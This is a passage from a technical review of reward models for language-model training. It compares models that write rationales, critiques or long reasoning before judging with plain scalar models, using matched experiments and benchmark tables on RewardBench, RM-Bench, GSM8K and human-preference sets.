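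Yu and colleagues tested the effect of this cue on their own models by rewriting the wrong answers in the same format as the correct ones. Their scalar model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%. The accuracy of Critic-RM, their reward model that writes a critique before its score, fell less, from 83.7% to 83.0% in one version and from 82.1% to 81.7% in the other. The models with critiques relied less on a shortcut, which is direct evidence of the inductive bias that rationales might provide.

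Rationales don't always have this effect. Mahan and colleagues also trained a judge on rationales from a model that had been given the correct verdict. It did about as well as STaR-DPO on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, but scored 69.5% on RewardBench, worse than the untrained judge. The version trained on UltraInteract scored 90.8% on held-out pairs and only 58.2% on RewardBench.

Mahan and colleagues think these rationales were too different from what the model would write on its own. Voting also made almost no difference to the UltraInteract version's RewardBench score, which was 58.19% with one vote and 58.16% with 32, while STaR-DPO gained almost five points. If the 32 rationales nearly always end in the same verdict, the model may be choosing a verdict from the input and then writing reasons to match, much as its training examples did. The researchers also used a learning rate twenty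 times higher for this model than for STaR-SFT, which could have damaged its general abilities whatever the rationales contained.

### Checking mathematics

The purpose of a rationale is clearest when an answer is either right or wrong. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to judge whether a solution to a problem was correct. They built three versions from Google's Gemma models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters. The scalar verifier outputs a number. The verdict-only verifier answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the solution is correct, and its score is the probability of "Yes". The rationale verifier goes through the solution step by step before it answers.

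Both verifiers that output text were also trained to write correct solutions, which improved their judgements. Since they shared this training on text, it can't explain the difference between them. The verdict-only verifier did about as well as the scalar one or slightly better, so the generative format alone improved judgements little here.

One test problem shows how a rationale can help. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but are 20% off as a bundle. The solution used $10 as the price of both together and got $8 for the bundle. The scalar verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The rationale verifier recalculated the step, got $16, and gave a score of 0.0015. Its rationales follow a fixed layout that states an expected result for each step and compares the solution with it, so the verifier in effect solves the problem again.

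The paper's headline gains compare the rationale verifier with having no verifier at all. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, best-of-16 selection raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Compared with the scalar verifier the gains are smaller, and they grow as the problems get further from the training data. Zhang and colleagues took verifiers trained only on grade-school problems and tested them on mathematics questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam:

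| MMLU subject | Scalar verifier | Rationale verifier, 32 votes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 90.6% | 91.1% | 0.5 |
| High school mathematics | 74.8% | 76.1% | 1.3 |
| College mathematics | 53.0% | 56.1% | 3.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 50.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 |

The last two subjects have only about 100 questions each, so a 3-point gain in either is about three questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the rationale verifier reached 44.6% with best-of-32 selection, while the verdict-only verifier stayed below 40%.

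The rationale verifier did best on two artificial tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting words alphabetically. It was trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of five or six. It raised the share of problems solved from 5.0% to 45.3%, nearly as high as a perfect verifier could reach. A program wrote the training rationales for these tasks, so they contained no errors and described exactly the right procedure, whereas few preference judgements have such a procedure.

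### How much came from a teacher?

Any of these gains could come partly from a stronger model's knowledge. Unlike Ye and colleagues, Ankner and colleagues used the stronger model's critiques only in training, but the critique model still received more information than the scalar model. Both received the 405B model's choice between the answers in each pair, but only the critique model also received a detailed account of what was good and bad about each answer.

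Ankner and colleagues didn't test whether the 4.65-point gain comes from training on the 405B model's critiques or from writing critiques at test time. A fair control would be a scalar model that first learns to write those critiques and then scores answers without writing any. It would keep most of the gain if the gain came from training. RewardBench's labels don't come from the 405B model, so the gain there is more than agreement with that model. The best-of-16 result is harder to trust, because the 405B model labelled the training pairs, wrote the critiques and judged the winners.

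The mathematics verifiers also learned from rationales written by a larger model. They were Gemma models, and the rationales came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which the paper describes as more capable. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that their method does not need a more capable model, because Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions as well as the rationales.

Gemini also saw a correct reference solution while it wrote the GSM8K rationales. The 7-billion-parameter rationale verifier solved 91.7% of the problems when trained on these rationales, and 87.8% when trained on rationales written without the reference. The verdict-only version of the same model solved roughly 88% to 90%, according to the paper's charts, so rationales improved on a plain verdict only when Gemini had seen the reference solution. However, the trained Gemma models did more than copy Gemini, since they were better judges than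 it was with the same number of votes.

STaR-DPO is evidence that a teacher isn't necessary, since it learned only from its own rationales and the labels. Mahan and colleagues also tested borrowed rationales directly, using the STaR-SFT method:

| Source of the rationales | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, three rounds | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 for all the training data | 62.6% | 70.5% |
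| GPT-4 for one round, then the model itself for two | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B for one round, then the model itself for two | 69.6% | 63.4% |

Training on GPT-4's rationales alone made the model worse than it was before training. They helped only after the model had also trained on its own rationales. The larger Llama model's rationales slightly improved performance on familiar data but greatly reduced it on RewardBench, where accuracy fell from 77.1% after the first round to 63.4% after the third. A strong teacher model therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement, at least with this training method. Mahan and colleagues didn't test STaR-DPO with a teacher model's rationales.

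Critic-RM is also trained without a teacher model. Yu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct write ten critiques of every answer, each with a score from 1 to 10. They dropped every pair in which the preferred answer didn't get the higher average score. The same model then either merged the remaining critiques into summaries or ranked them and kept the best two. Training concentrated on writing critiques in the first pass through the data and shifted towards scoring in the second.

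With a single critique per answer, Critic-RM scored 89.6% on RewardBench with summaries and 90.5% with ranking. A scalar model built from the same Llama model and the same preference data scored 86.4%. A gain of 3.2 to 4.1 points with no teacher and no voting looks like good evidence for the critique, but the comparison changes other things too:

- **The filter changes the training data.** Critic-RM did worse without it, and Yu and colleagues give no result for a scalar model trained on the filtered pairs. Some of the gain may come from dropping doubtful labels.
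- **The critique instructions contain advice.** For safety questions, they tell the model that the better response refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, which is close to what RewardBench's safety section tests. Safety accuracy rose from 83.8% to more than 94%. Across the other three categories, the average gain was 1.0 point with summaries and 2.3 points with ranking.

Yu and colleagues also retrained Critique-out-Loud on their own preference data, and it scored 87.6%, only 1.2 points above their scalar model. The gain was probably small partly because their scalar model started from a version of Llama that had already learned to follow instructions. Their scalar model scored about nine points higher than the 70B scalar model in the original experiment, and a stronger baseline leaves less for critiques to add. Ye and colleagues found the same when they started from Command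 R.

### One rationale or 32

Mahan et al. and Zhang et al. report most of their results with 32 rationales per judgement, but both also report results with just one, which changes the comparison considerably. The GSM8K figures in the first two columns below are estimated from charts, and the STaR-DPO figures come from an appendix that differs slightly from the main text.

| Test and reasoning model | Verdict only | One rationale | 32 rationales |
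|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback, STaR-DPO | 73% to 74% | 72.1% | 73.6% |
| RewardBench, STaR-DPO trained on UltraFeedback | 78.9% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| GSM8K best-of-16, 7B rationale verifier | 88% to 90% | about 89% | 91.7% |

Nearly all of STaR-DPO's 3.7-point lead over the verdict-only model on RewardBench comes from voting over several rationales. With a single rationale, it leads by 0.3 points, which is less than the sampling error of about three-quarters of a point on a score of 79%.

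That lead is related to the rationales, because sampling 32 letters from a verdict-only model recovers the letter it already favoured, while a model that writes 32 rationales can examine the pair in different ways. But a developer who can generate only one rationale per comparison shouldn't expect the published improvement. A fairer test would also give the verdict-only model more compute, for example by averaging several separately trained copies.

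A single rationale helped on some harder or less familiar questions. On MMLU college mathematics, it beat the scalar verifier. For STaR-DPO trained on UltraInteract, voting added 4.8 points on RewardBench as a whole. If voting added about as much on the reasoning questions, a single rationale would still have beaten the verdict-only model there by more than 11 points. Critic-RM gained only 0.5 to 0.9 points from 32 critiques, so its advantage over the scalar model doesn't depend on voting.

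### Human choices

Very few of these results measure agreement with people rather than correctness or agreement with GPT-4. Yu and colleagues included two test sets based on human judgements: votes on Reddit posts (SHP, 3,000 pairs) and ratings of answers to open-ended questions (QA Feedback, about 2,000 pairs).

| Reward model | SHP | QA Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 65.1% | 58.3% |
| Critique-out-Loud, retrained | 64.8% | 59.2% |
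| Critic-RM with summaries | 67.9% | 60.4% |
| Critic-RM with ranking | 66.2% | 60.2% |

Each score has a standard error of about one point, so Critic-RM's gains of 1.1 to 2.8 points are weak evidence at best, and the retrained Critique-out-Loud is indistinguishable from the scalar model. The filter that helped Critic-RM on RewardBench may have helped here too. Neither test set isolates questions of taste, which a later study addressed by comparing the same kinds of reward model on creative writing.

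## Does training the rationales by reinforcement learning change the result?

Several of the 2024 models needed 32 votes per comparison to beat a model that wrote no rationale. In 2025, research groups adopted the method DeepSeek had used to train its reasoning model R1. The reward model writes its own rationales and is rewarded for each one that ends in the labelled verdict. After this training, a single rationale usually beats an immediate verdict, but most of the improvement is on mathematics and other questions with checkable answers. In general conversation, the models agree with people only slightly more often, if at all.

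### One training step

Most groups use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, apply it to each preference pair in four steps:

1. The reward model writes eight rationales, each ending in a verdict.
2. A rationale earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the rationale's advantage.
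4. An update makes rationales with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much one update can change a rationale's probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to the version that entered this stage.

If *R_i* is the reward of rationale *i*, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\hat{\sigma}_R}$$

If five of the eight rationales for the earlier question about two ocean species choose A, the labelled answer, the average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.518. Each of the five gets an advantage of 0.375/0.518 ≈ 0.72, and each of the three that chose B gets −0.625/0.518 ≈ −1.21. If four of the five counted the species and the fifth only praised A for being short, all five would still get 0.72, because the reward depends only on the verdict.

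When all eight rationales for a pair reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair, whether the verdict is right or wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, has its largest gradient when the model confidently disagrees with the label. If only one rationale in ten reaches the labelled verdict, 43% of groups of eight will contain none that do (0.9⁸). The lack of updates from these groups can protect the model from mislabelled pairs, but it can also stop the model from learning a real preference that its rationales rarely support.

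Unlike plain STaR, GRPO also learns from failures, and it draws new rationales from the current model throughout training.

### Taking the rationale away

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a Qwen2.5 model to imitate written justifications before applying reinforcement learning. A strong model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes each justification after being shown a pair of responses and the correct verdict. The Qwen2.5 model learns to reproduce about 8,700 of these justifications. The reinforcement learning stage then uses GRPO on a larger collection of public pairs from chat, code and mathematics.

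The prompt has RM-R1 classify each question before judging the two answers. If the question needs reasoning, the model solves it and then compares both answers with its own solution. If it's a chat question, the model writes a rubric with a weight for each criterion, justifies the weights, and applies the rubric to both answers.

Chen and colleagues added these parts one at a time to a 32-billion-parameter model. Its RewardBench score was 85.8% before training and 89.5% after reinforcement learning alone. Adding rubrics raised the score to 90.1%, adding question classification raised it to 90.8%, and adding the imitation stage raised it to 91.4%. They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, although it accounted for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained. The imitation stage may help partly by keeping training stable. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained without it, rationales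 grew steadily longer until the reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

Every version in that sequence writes reasons, so the sequence can't show whether reasons are needed. Another experiment from the same paper can, because some of the models in it learned to name the better answer immediately:

| Training of the 32B model | Writes a rationale | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
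| All pairs, labels only | No | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Imitation of rationales, then all pairs with labels only | No | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Imitation of rationales, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | Yes | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |
| About 9,000 pairs, labels only | No | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| About 9,000 pairs, imitation of rationales | Yes | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |

With all the data, the full method beats training on labels alone by 3.8 points on average. The gain is 7.1 points on RMB, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 0.5 on RewardBench, where it is about one standard error.

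The model in the second row first learned to write the stronger model's rationales and then learned to give verdicts without them, which is close to the control missing from the Critique-out-Loud experiment. It kept only 0.4 points of the 3.8-point gain. The gain therefore seems to depend on writing rationales at test time rather than on knowledge they left in the weights, although the later training on labels could have erased some of that knowledge.

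The stronger model still matters, since imitating its rationales on 9,000 pairs was enough to raise the RMB score by 5.1 points over training on the same labels. RMB's labels come from GPT-4, so a model may agree with them more often because it has learned to write rationales like those of a large commercial model.

One of the paper's examples also shows that an outcome-only reward doesn't penalise a doubtful medical claim in the rationale as long as the verdict is right. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A version trained without the imitation stage chose the longer list of symptoms and praised its organisation. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and chose the other answer, which matched the label. But its rationale criticised the first answer for including vision loss as an untypical symptom, when vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, which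 can block blood vessels in the eye.

*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) offers a comparison without an imitation stage. Its model, RRM, starts from versions of Qwen that had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1's output. GRPO then rewards correct verdicts, with no example rationales about judging. The researchers also trained a model called DirectJudge from the same starting models and data to give its verdict at once. The RewardBench scores below use a single rationale:

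| Category | DirectJudge 7B | RRM 7B | DirectJudge 32B | RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.0% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 69.7% | 70.4% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 85.5% | 80.7% | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 79.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Overall | 80.2% | 82.2% | 90.4% | 91.2% |

Writing reasons raised the score in the reasoning category by 10.5 points at 7B and 7.4 at 32B. It lowered the average score across the other three categories by 0.8 points at 7B and 1.4 at 32B. With sixteen votes, the 32B model's average on those three categories rose to 89.7%, still slightly below DirectJudge's 90.2%.

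RRM did better than DirectJudge on PandaLM Test, a set of comparisons that people labelled for qualities such as clarity and formality. Agreement with the human labels rose from 70.3% to 72.9% for the 7B models and from 76.7% to 78.8% for the 32B models. These gains are modest, but the test measures human preference directly. DirectJudge may have been at a disadvantage because its starting model had been trained to think before answering and then had to unlearn this.

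Reinforcement learning changed the rationales that RRM writes. The researchers searched them for words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which suggest that a model is checking its work or changing its approach. For the 32B model, the share of rationales with signs of self-checking rose from 53% before training to 63% after, while the share with signs of breaking the problem into parts fell from 17% to 8%. Keywords are a crude measure, but these changes suggest that the model moved from solving the problem towards comparing the two answers.

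### Short and long rationales from the same pairs

Think-RM varies the length of the rationale as well as its presence. Hong and colleagues trained every version from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on human labels from HelpSteer2-Preference. For each pair, QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, wrote ten chains of thought, and the researchers kept the longest one that reached the labelled verdict. They dropped the pairs where none did, leaving about 6,000. They then trained the Think-RM model to imitate the long chains before training it further with GRPO.

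They compared it with a scalar model and two models that write short rationales, all trained on the same 6,000 pairs. One of the short-rationale models learned from the annotators' own written reasons. The other learned from the explanations QwQ-32B gave after it had finished thinking. On RM-Bench, only the long rationales helped:

| Model from Hong and colleagues | Chat | Code | Mathematics | Safety | Overall | Average tokens |
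|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 61.1% | 53.9% | 59.5% | 88.3% | 68.3% | none |
| Short rationale, written by people | 60.9% | 51.9% | 59.3% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 102 |
| Short rationale, from QwQ-32B | 59.4% | 52.1% | 58.3% | 88.9% | 67.5% | 401 |
| Long rationale, imitation only | 67.9% | 56.3% | 71.7% | 91.2% | 75.2% | 3,229 |
| Long rationale, with reinforcement learning | 66.4% | 54.7% | 72.3% | 91.5% | 75.1% | 1,799 |

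(The overall scores are not plain averages of the four domains.)

The third and fourth rows share a teacher, base model and labels, so the 13.4-point difference in mathematics comes from the kind of rationale the model learned to write. Voting over sixteen short rationales from the QwQ-trained model didn't eliminate this difference. It used about 6,300 tokens per comparison and scored 68.6% overall, far below the score with one long rationale. Accuracy on code barely improved with any method and stayed close to chance.

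Reinforcement learning did not raise the RM-Bench score, though it shortened the rationales by 44%. It did improve agreement with human labels. On held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the model trained only by imitation agreed with the human label 74.9% of the time, close to the scalar model's 75.6%, and reinforcement learning raised its agreement to 81.5%. The validation set has only about 350 pairs, so each score has a standard error of roughly two points, but a rise this large is hard to attribute to chance. Imitating long rationales seems to have taught the model to check answers, and the reward for matching labels then seems to have taught it what these annotators liked.

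That second lesson held only partly on the more varied HelpSteer3. Think-RM beat the scalar model there by 1.4 points overall, 73.3% to 71.9%. It led by 7.4 points on code, tied at 70.7% on general questions, and was slightly behind on multilingual and STEM questions. The human-written rationales also helped less on HelpSteer3, adding 0.2 points compared with 5.4 on HelpSteer2.

The matched data may also make Think-RM look slightly better by comparison. A scalar model doesn't need rationales, so it could also have trained on the pairs that the researchers discarded when QwQ-32B failed to justify the label.

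Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies on 3,000 prompts. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer. After a correction for length, the policy trained with the scalar model won 27.5% of comparisons. Policies trained with short rationales won about 31.8%, and those trained with long rationales won 31.6% or 31.9%, depending on the form of the verdict, so long rationales gave no clear advantage over short ones. Without the correction, one policy trained with long rationales from Think-RM won 47.2%, against 40% to 41% for the short-rationale versions, but its answers were about 17% longer. The four-point lead over the scalar model could come from the training method, because the scalar model scored answers one at a time while the others compared them in pairs, and Hong and colleagues had designed a new method for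 training with pairwise rewards.

### When critiques don't help the scalar model

Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Think-J*, compared more kinds of reward model on the same data than any other group. They first trained their own model, Think-J, on 707 rationales by DeepSeek-R1, keeping only the explanation that follows R1's long reasoning. They then tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. The online kind uses GRPO, with reward terms for the correct verdict, for format and for predicting the strength of the preference. In the offline kind, a second model writes a justification for the opposite verdict, so that the judge has a good and a bad rationale to learn from.

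They trained each model on two sets of human preferences, HelpSteer2-Preference and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and tested it on RewardBench. Two of the baselines are scalar models that take a critique as input before scoring. One generates its own critiques, following the Critique-out-Loud design, and the other uses critiques from DeepSeek-R1.

| Base model and training data | Verdict only | Scalar | Scalar with its own critiques | Scalar with R1's critiques | Think-J |
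|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HH-RLHF | 72.2% | 79.7% | 80.4% | 80.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | 54.6% | 83.9% | 80.6% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | 77.0% | 79.0% | 77.2% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 | 83.5% | 77.3% | 77.3% | 75.6% | 85.3% |

Critiques helped the scalar model only in the first row. Averaged over all four rows, the scalar model did 1.1 points worse with its own critiques than without any, and 1.4 points worse with R1's. Huang and colleagues call this worse than expected and suggest that critiques can add noise. Ankner and colleagues, by contrast, reported a gain of 4.65 points for a model of the same size.

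The scalar baseline may explain some of the disagreement. After training on HelpSteer2, the plain scalar model scored 91.8% on RewardBench's reasoning questions when it started from Llama and 61.4% when it started from Qwen. Mathematical skill is unlikely to explain the 30-point gap, since the two models are so similar and were trained on identical labels. They may instead have learned opposite preferences about formatting, which Yu and colleagues found differs between the right and wrong answers to those questions. If so, critiques that made the Llama model rely less on formatting would have lowered its score, because its formatting preference happened to favour the right answers.

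Think-J beats the better of its two baselines without critiques in every row, by 1.4, 0.2, 3.0 and 1.8 points. In the second row it beats the verdict-only model by 29.5 points, but that model scored 14 points below untrained Llama, so its training had probably failed. Huang and colleagues also report whichever kind of reinforcement learning did better in each case. In the second row the offline version scored 83.2%, lower than the scalar model.

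The evidence for reinforcement learning over imitation is stronger. Huang and colleagues trained another judge to imitate only correct rationales, roughly as plain STaR does. Think-J beat this judge by 2.3 to 9.3 points across the four settings. Huang and colleagues, like Mahan and colleagues, attribute such differences to learning from wrong verdicts.

However, Huang and colleagues disagree with Hong and colleagues about how long rationales should be. After online training on HelpSteer2, the Llama judge reached 78.7% when it began from R1's full reasoning, 80.8% when it began with no example rationales, and 84.1% when it began from the shortened explanations. Huang and colleagues think that one key point is enough to settle most comparisons. But Chen and colleagues found that average accuracy rose as they increased the limit on a rationale from 512 to 8,192 tokens in both training and testing.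 The number of examples might explain the disagreement, since Think-RM was trained to imitate thousands of long rationales and Think-J only 707, but nobody has tested that directly.

Huang and colleagues also divided HH-RLHF into four groups by label quality, as estimated by another reward model. On the two groups with better labels, a scalar model did as well as Think-J or slightly better. On the two with worse labels, it fell below chance, while Think-J stayed fairly steady. An inductive bias would produce this pattern, since the model's own reasons limit how much bad labels can affect its judgements.

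### Systems without a clean baseline

*JudgeLRM* (2025) trains Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. It compares the larger one with a version of the same base model that learned to judge by supervised fine-tuning. Across subject areas, the gain in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, closely follows the share of tasks that need reasoning:

$$\text{gain} = 0.2 \times \text{share} - 1.05$$

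The paper's text calls this trend negative, but the slope is positive. If the share is a percentage, an area where half the tasks need reasoning would gain about 9 points, and an area where almost none do would lose about 1 point. The comparison changes both the training method and the reasoning, so it can't separate their effects. The pattern does agree with RRM's results by category.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, extend the method to prompts with no checkable answer. They turn both these and checkable prompts into comparisons with a known verdict, so that every judgement can earn a clear reward. The trained judges write out criteria, produce their own reference answers and recheck whether each response is correct. The ablations in the abstract vary the length and content of the thinking, the reward and the training method. The abstract's main comparisons are with o1-mini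 and DeepSeek-R1, which differ from J1 in size and training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of thinking.

### Training the rationale to inform a scalar model

Outcome-only training rewards a rationale for reaching the right verdict, which doesn't guarantee that the rationale is useful to a scorer that reads it. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues addressed this with LatentRM. A writer model reads the prompt and all the candidate answers, sets out criteria, evaluates each answer and gives it a written score. A scalar model, which starts as a copy of the writer with a new output layer, then reads everything and produces the final scores.

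The writer's reward is the log-probability that the scalar model gives to the labelled preference *z* after reading the input *x* and the rationale *r*. On average, this reward is a lower bound on the log of the sum over rationales from earlier:

$$\log \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(z \mid x, r) \;\geq\; \sum_r p(r \mid x) \log p(z \mid x, r)$$

With the probabilities from the ocean-species example, the left side is log 0.62 ≈ −0.48 and the right side is 0.6 × log 0.9 + 0.4 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.71. The bound gives extra weight to bad rationales, so raising it trains the writer to make every rationale usable.

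In training, the writer produces eight rationales for each input, and each rationale's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. A rationale that brings the probability of the labelled answer to 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, while one that brings it only to 0.69 gets −0.37. Outcome-only training would give both the same reward. The scalar model trains on the same rationales at the same time, and no stronger model supplies any text.

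Lee and colleagues compared LatentRM with a plain scalar model, both built from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trained on the same 43,000 examples. They measured results on familiar data with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that, for pairs, equals twice the accuracy minus one. On human-labelled STEM and coding questions, tau rose from 0.600 to 0.712, or from 80% to about 86% accuracy. On general instructions from UltraFeedback, tau hardly changed, from 0.649 to 0.662. On safety, it fell from 0.929 to 0.850.

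The gap was wider outside the training data. LatentRM scored 82.8% on RM-Bench, against 75.7% for the scalar model, and 72.1% against 65.8% on PPE's correctness half. The gains were again concentrated in mathematics. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 90.9% on mathematics questions but by only 1.8 points on code. LatentRM did much worse on PPE's instruction-following questions, at 55.4% against 64.1%.

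The RM-Bench results, split by difficulty, suggest that LatentRM relies less on style. In the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, LatentRM raised accuracy from 61.6% to 81.3%. In the easy ones, where style favours the right answer, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 83.5%.

Much of the advantage on unfamiliar data existed before any training. The original Qwen model, prompted to write reasons and scores, got 77.8% on RM-Bench and 67.2% on PPE, both higher than the trained scalar model. Training it by reinforcement learning to write correct rankings raised its RM-Bench score to 81.3% but lowered its PPE score to 64.0%. LatentRM avoided that drop, perhaps because a scalar output can separate answers that would get the same written score. Its scalar output often ranked the answers correctly even when its written scores favoured the wrong one, so the model's written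 verdict can differ from its final one.

LatentRM had two other advantages over the scalar baseline. It received all the answers together, while the baseline scored each one alone, and it used two networks instead of one. The results also come from a single training run.

### The matched comparisons together

The table lists the experiments that hold the base model and training pairs fixed. A positive number means the model that writes a rationale did better, and every figure is based on one rationale per judgement. The comparisons by Chen and colleagues and in *Reward Reasoning Model* use the pairwise format for both models. The others use a scalar baseline, so they also change how the answers are presented to the model.

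| Study | Base model | Training data | Change in the rationale | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5 32B | Public pairs from chat, code and mathematics | None to a rubric or worked solution | RewardBench +0.5, RM-Bench +3.7, RMB +7.1 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | R1-distilled Qwen 7B | Public and model-labelled pairs | None to long reasoning | RewardBench +2.0, PandaLM Test +2.6 |
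| *Reward Reasoning Model* | R1-distilled Qwen 32B | The same sources, plus pairs with checkable answers | None to long reasoning | RewardBench +0.8, PandaLM Test +2.1 |
| Hong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 6,000 human-labelled pairs | None to short, human-written reasons (no reinforcement learning) | RewardBench +2.7, RM-Bench −0.5, HelpSteer3 +0.2 |
| Hong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | The same 6,000 pairs | None to long reasoning | RewardBench +8.3, RM-Bench +6.8, HelpSteer3 +1.4 |
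| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | HH-RLHF or HelpSteer2 | None to a short explanation | RewardBench +1.4 or +0.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | HH-RLHF or HelpSteer2 | None to a short explanation | RewardBench +3.0 or +8.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 43,000 examples from five sources | None to a rationale that a scalar model reads | RM-Bench +7.1, PPE correctness +6.3 |

Most of the baselines were also trained with a different loss, which matters when labels are noisy. Suppose a model gives the labelled answer a probability of only 0.1. The ordinary loss then pulls towards the label with a strength of 0.9. GRPO, applied to a model that outputs only a letter, would pull with an average strength of about 0.3 in large groups (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9). Some of the resistance to bad labels that Huang and colleagues found could therefore come from the training objective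 rather than the rationales. Training a verdict-only model with GRPO on the same pairs would separate the two effects.

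## How do reasoning and non-reasoning reward models compare on hard benchmarks?

Matched experiments isolate the effect of a rationale, but few include the strongest scalar models. On hard public benchmarks, the best scalar model scores higher than every trained reasoning model in the table below, but it was trained on 26 million preference pairs, compared with about 50,000 for the strongest reasoning models. When a scalar and a reasoning model share a base model, which one scores higher depends on the test, and reasoning helps most on questions that take several steps to check.

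### Scores side by side

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores below for the Skywork models, J1, the two prompted judges and INF-ORM, a large scalar model. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports those for RRM, RM-R1 and its own model, BR-RM. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that lists the differences between two answers before judging them. Rubric-RM writes its own criteria first, and its RewardBench 2 score comes from *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). A dash means these papers give no figure.

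| Model and base model | Type | Preference pairs | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RMB | PPE, human half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 26 million | 92.8% | 84.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 77.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 26 million | 82.6% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% | 70.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 4B | Scalar | 26 million | 81.6% | 75.5% | 69.5% | 80.6% | 69.5% |
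| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | – | 75.4% | 76.5% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 64.2% |
| First Skywork-Reward (v0.2), Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 80,000 | 64.7% | 71.8% | 62.9% | 66.6% | 62.2% |
| BR-RM, Qwen3 14B | Reasoning | about 51,000 | 85.9% | – | – | 74.7% | – |
| BR-RM, Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | about 51,000 | 85.0% | – | – | 71.8% | – |
| RRM, R1-distilled Qwen 32B | Reasoning | – | 84.0% | – | – | 70.0% | – |
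| LatentRM, Qwen3 4B | Reasoning, scalar output | 43,000 | 82.8% | – | – | – | – |
| J1, Llama 70B | Reasoning | – | 82.7% | – | 60.0% | – | 66.3% |
| RM-R1, Qwen2.5 32B | Reasoning | – | 79.1% | – | – | 73.0% | – |
| RightDiff, Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | 55,000 | 76.1% | – | – | – | – |
| Think-RM, Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning | 6,000 | 75.1% | – | – | – | – |
| J1, Llama 8B | Reasoning | – | 73.4% | – | 42.0% | – | 60.3% |
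| Rubric-RM, Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | – | 70.0% | 54.4% | – | – | – |
| o3-mini, high effort | Prompted judge | none | – | – | 86.2% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted judge | none | – | 77.2% | – | – | – |

(The BR-RM figure is an upper limit, from 400 training steps with 128 comparisons each.)

Only the last column records human choices. The 8-billion-parameter J1 leads the first Skywork-Reward model by 8.7 points on RM-Bench but trails it by 1.9 points on human votes. The two models were trained on different data, so the rationales may not explain these gaps. Still, a model can score higher at spotting errors without agreeing more with people.

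J1's low JudgeBench scores partly reflect the stricter rule for pairwise judges. RewardBench 2 has few results for trained reasoning models. In *Beyond Rubrics*, a 4-billion-parameter version of Rubric-RM was less accurate on RewardBench 2 when it wrote its own criteria first (51.3%) than when it judged without them (56.5%).

### A scalar model with far more data

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of scalar models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and concentrated on finding the unreliable labels. Their first stage repeats a cycle eight times:

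1. Human annotators check a small set of pairs. They can use search engines, run code and consult language models, but they make the final decision themselves.
2. A scalar model trains on pairs that language models labelled, and the researchers test it on the human-checked pairs.
3. For each test pair, they retrieve similar unchecked pairs, with more for the pairs the model found hard. If the model gives the correct choice a probability *p* of 0.5 or less, they retrieve eight. Otherwise they retrieve 8(1 − *p*), rounded up, so a probability of 0.7 brings in three.
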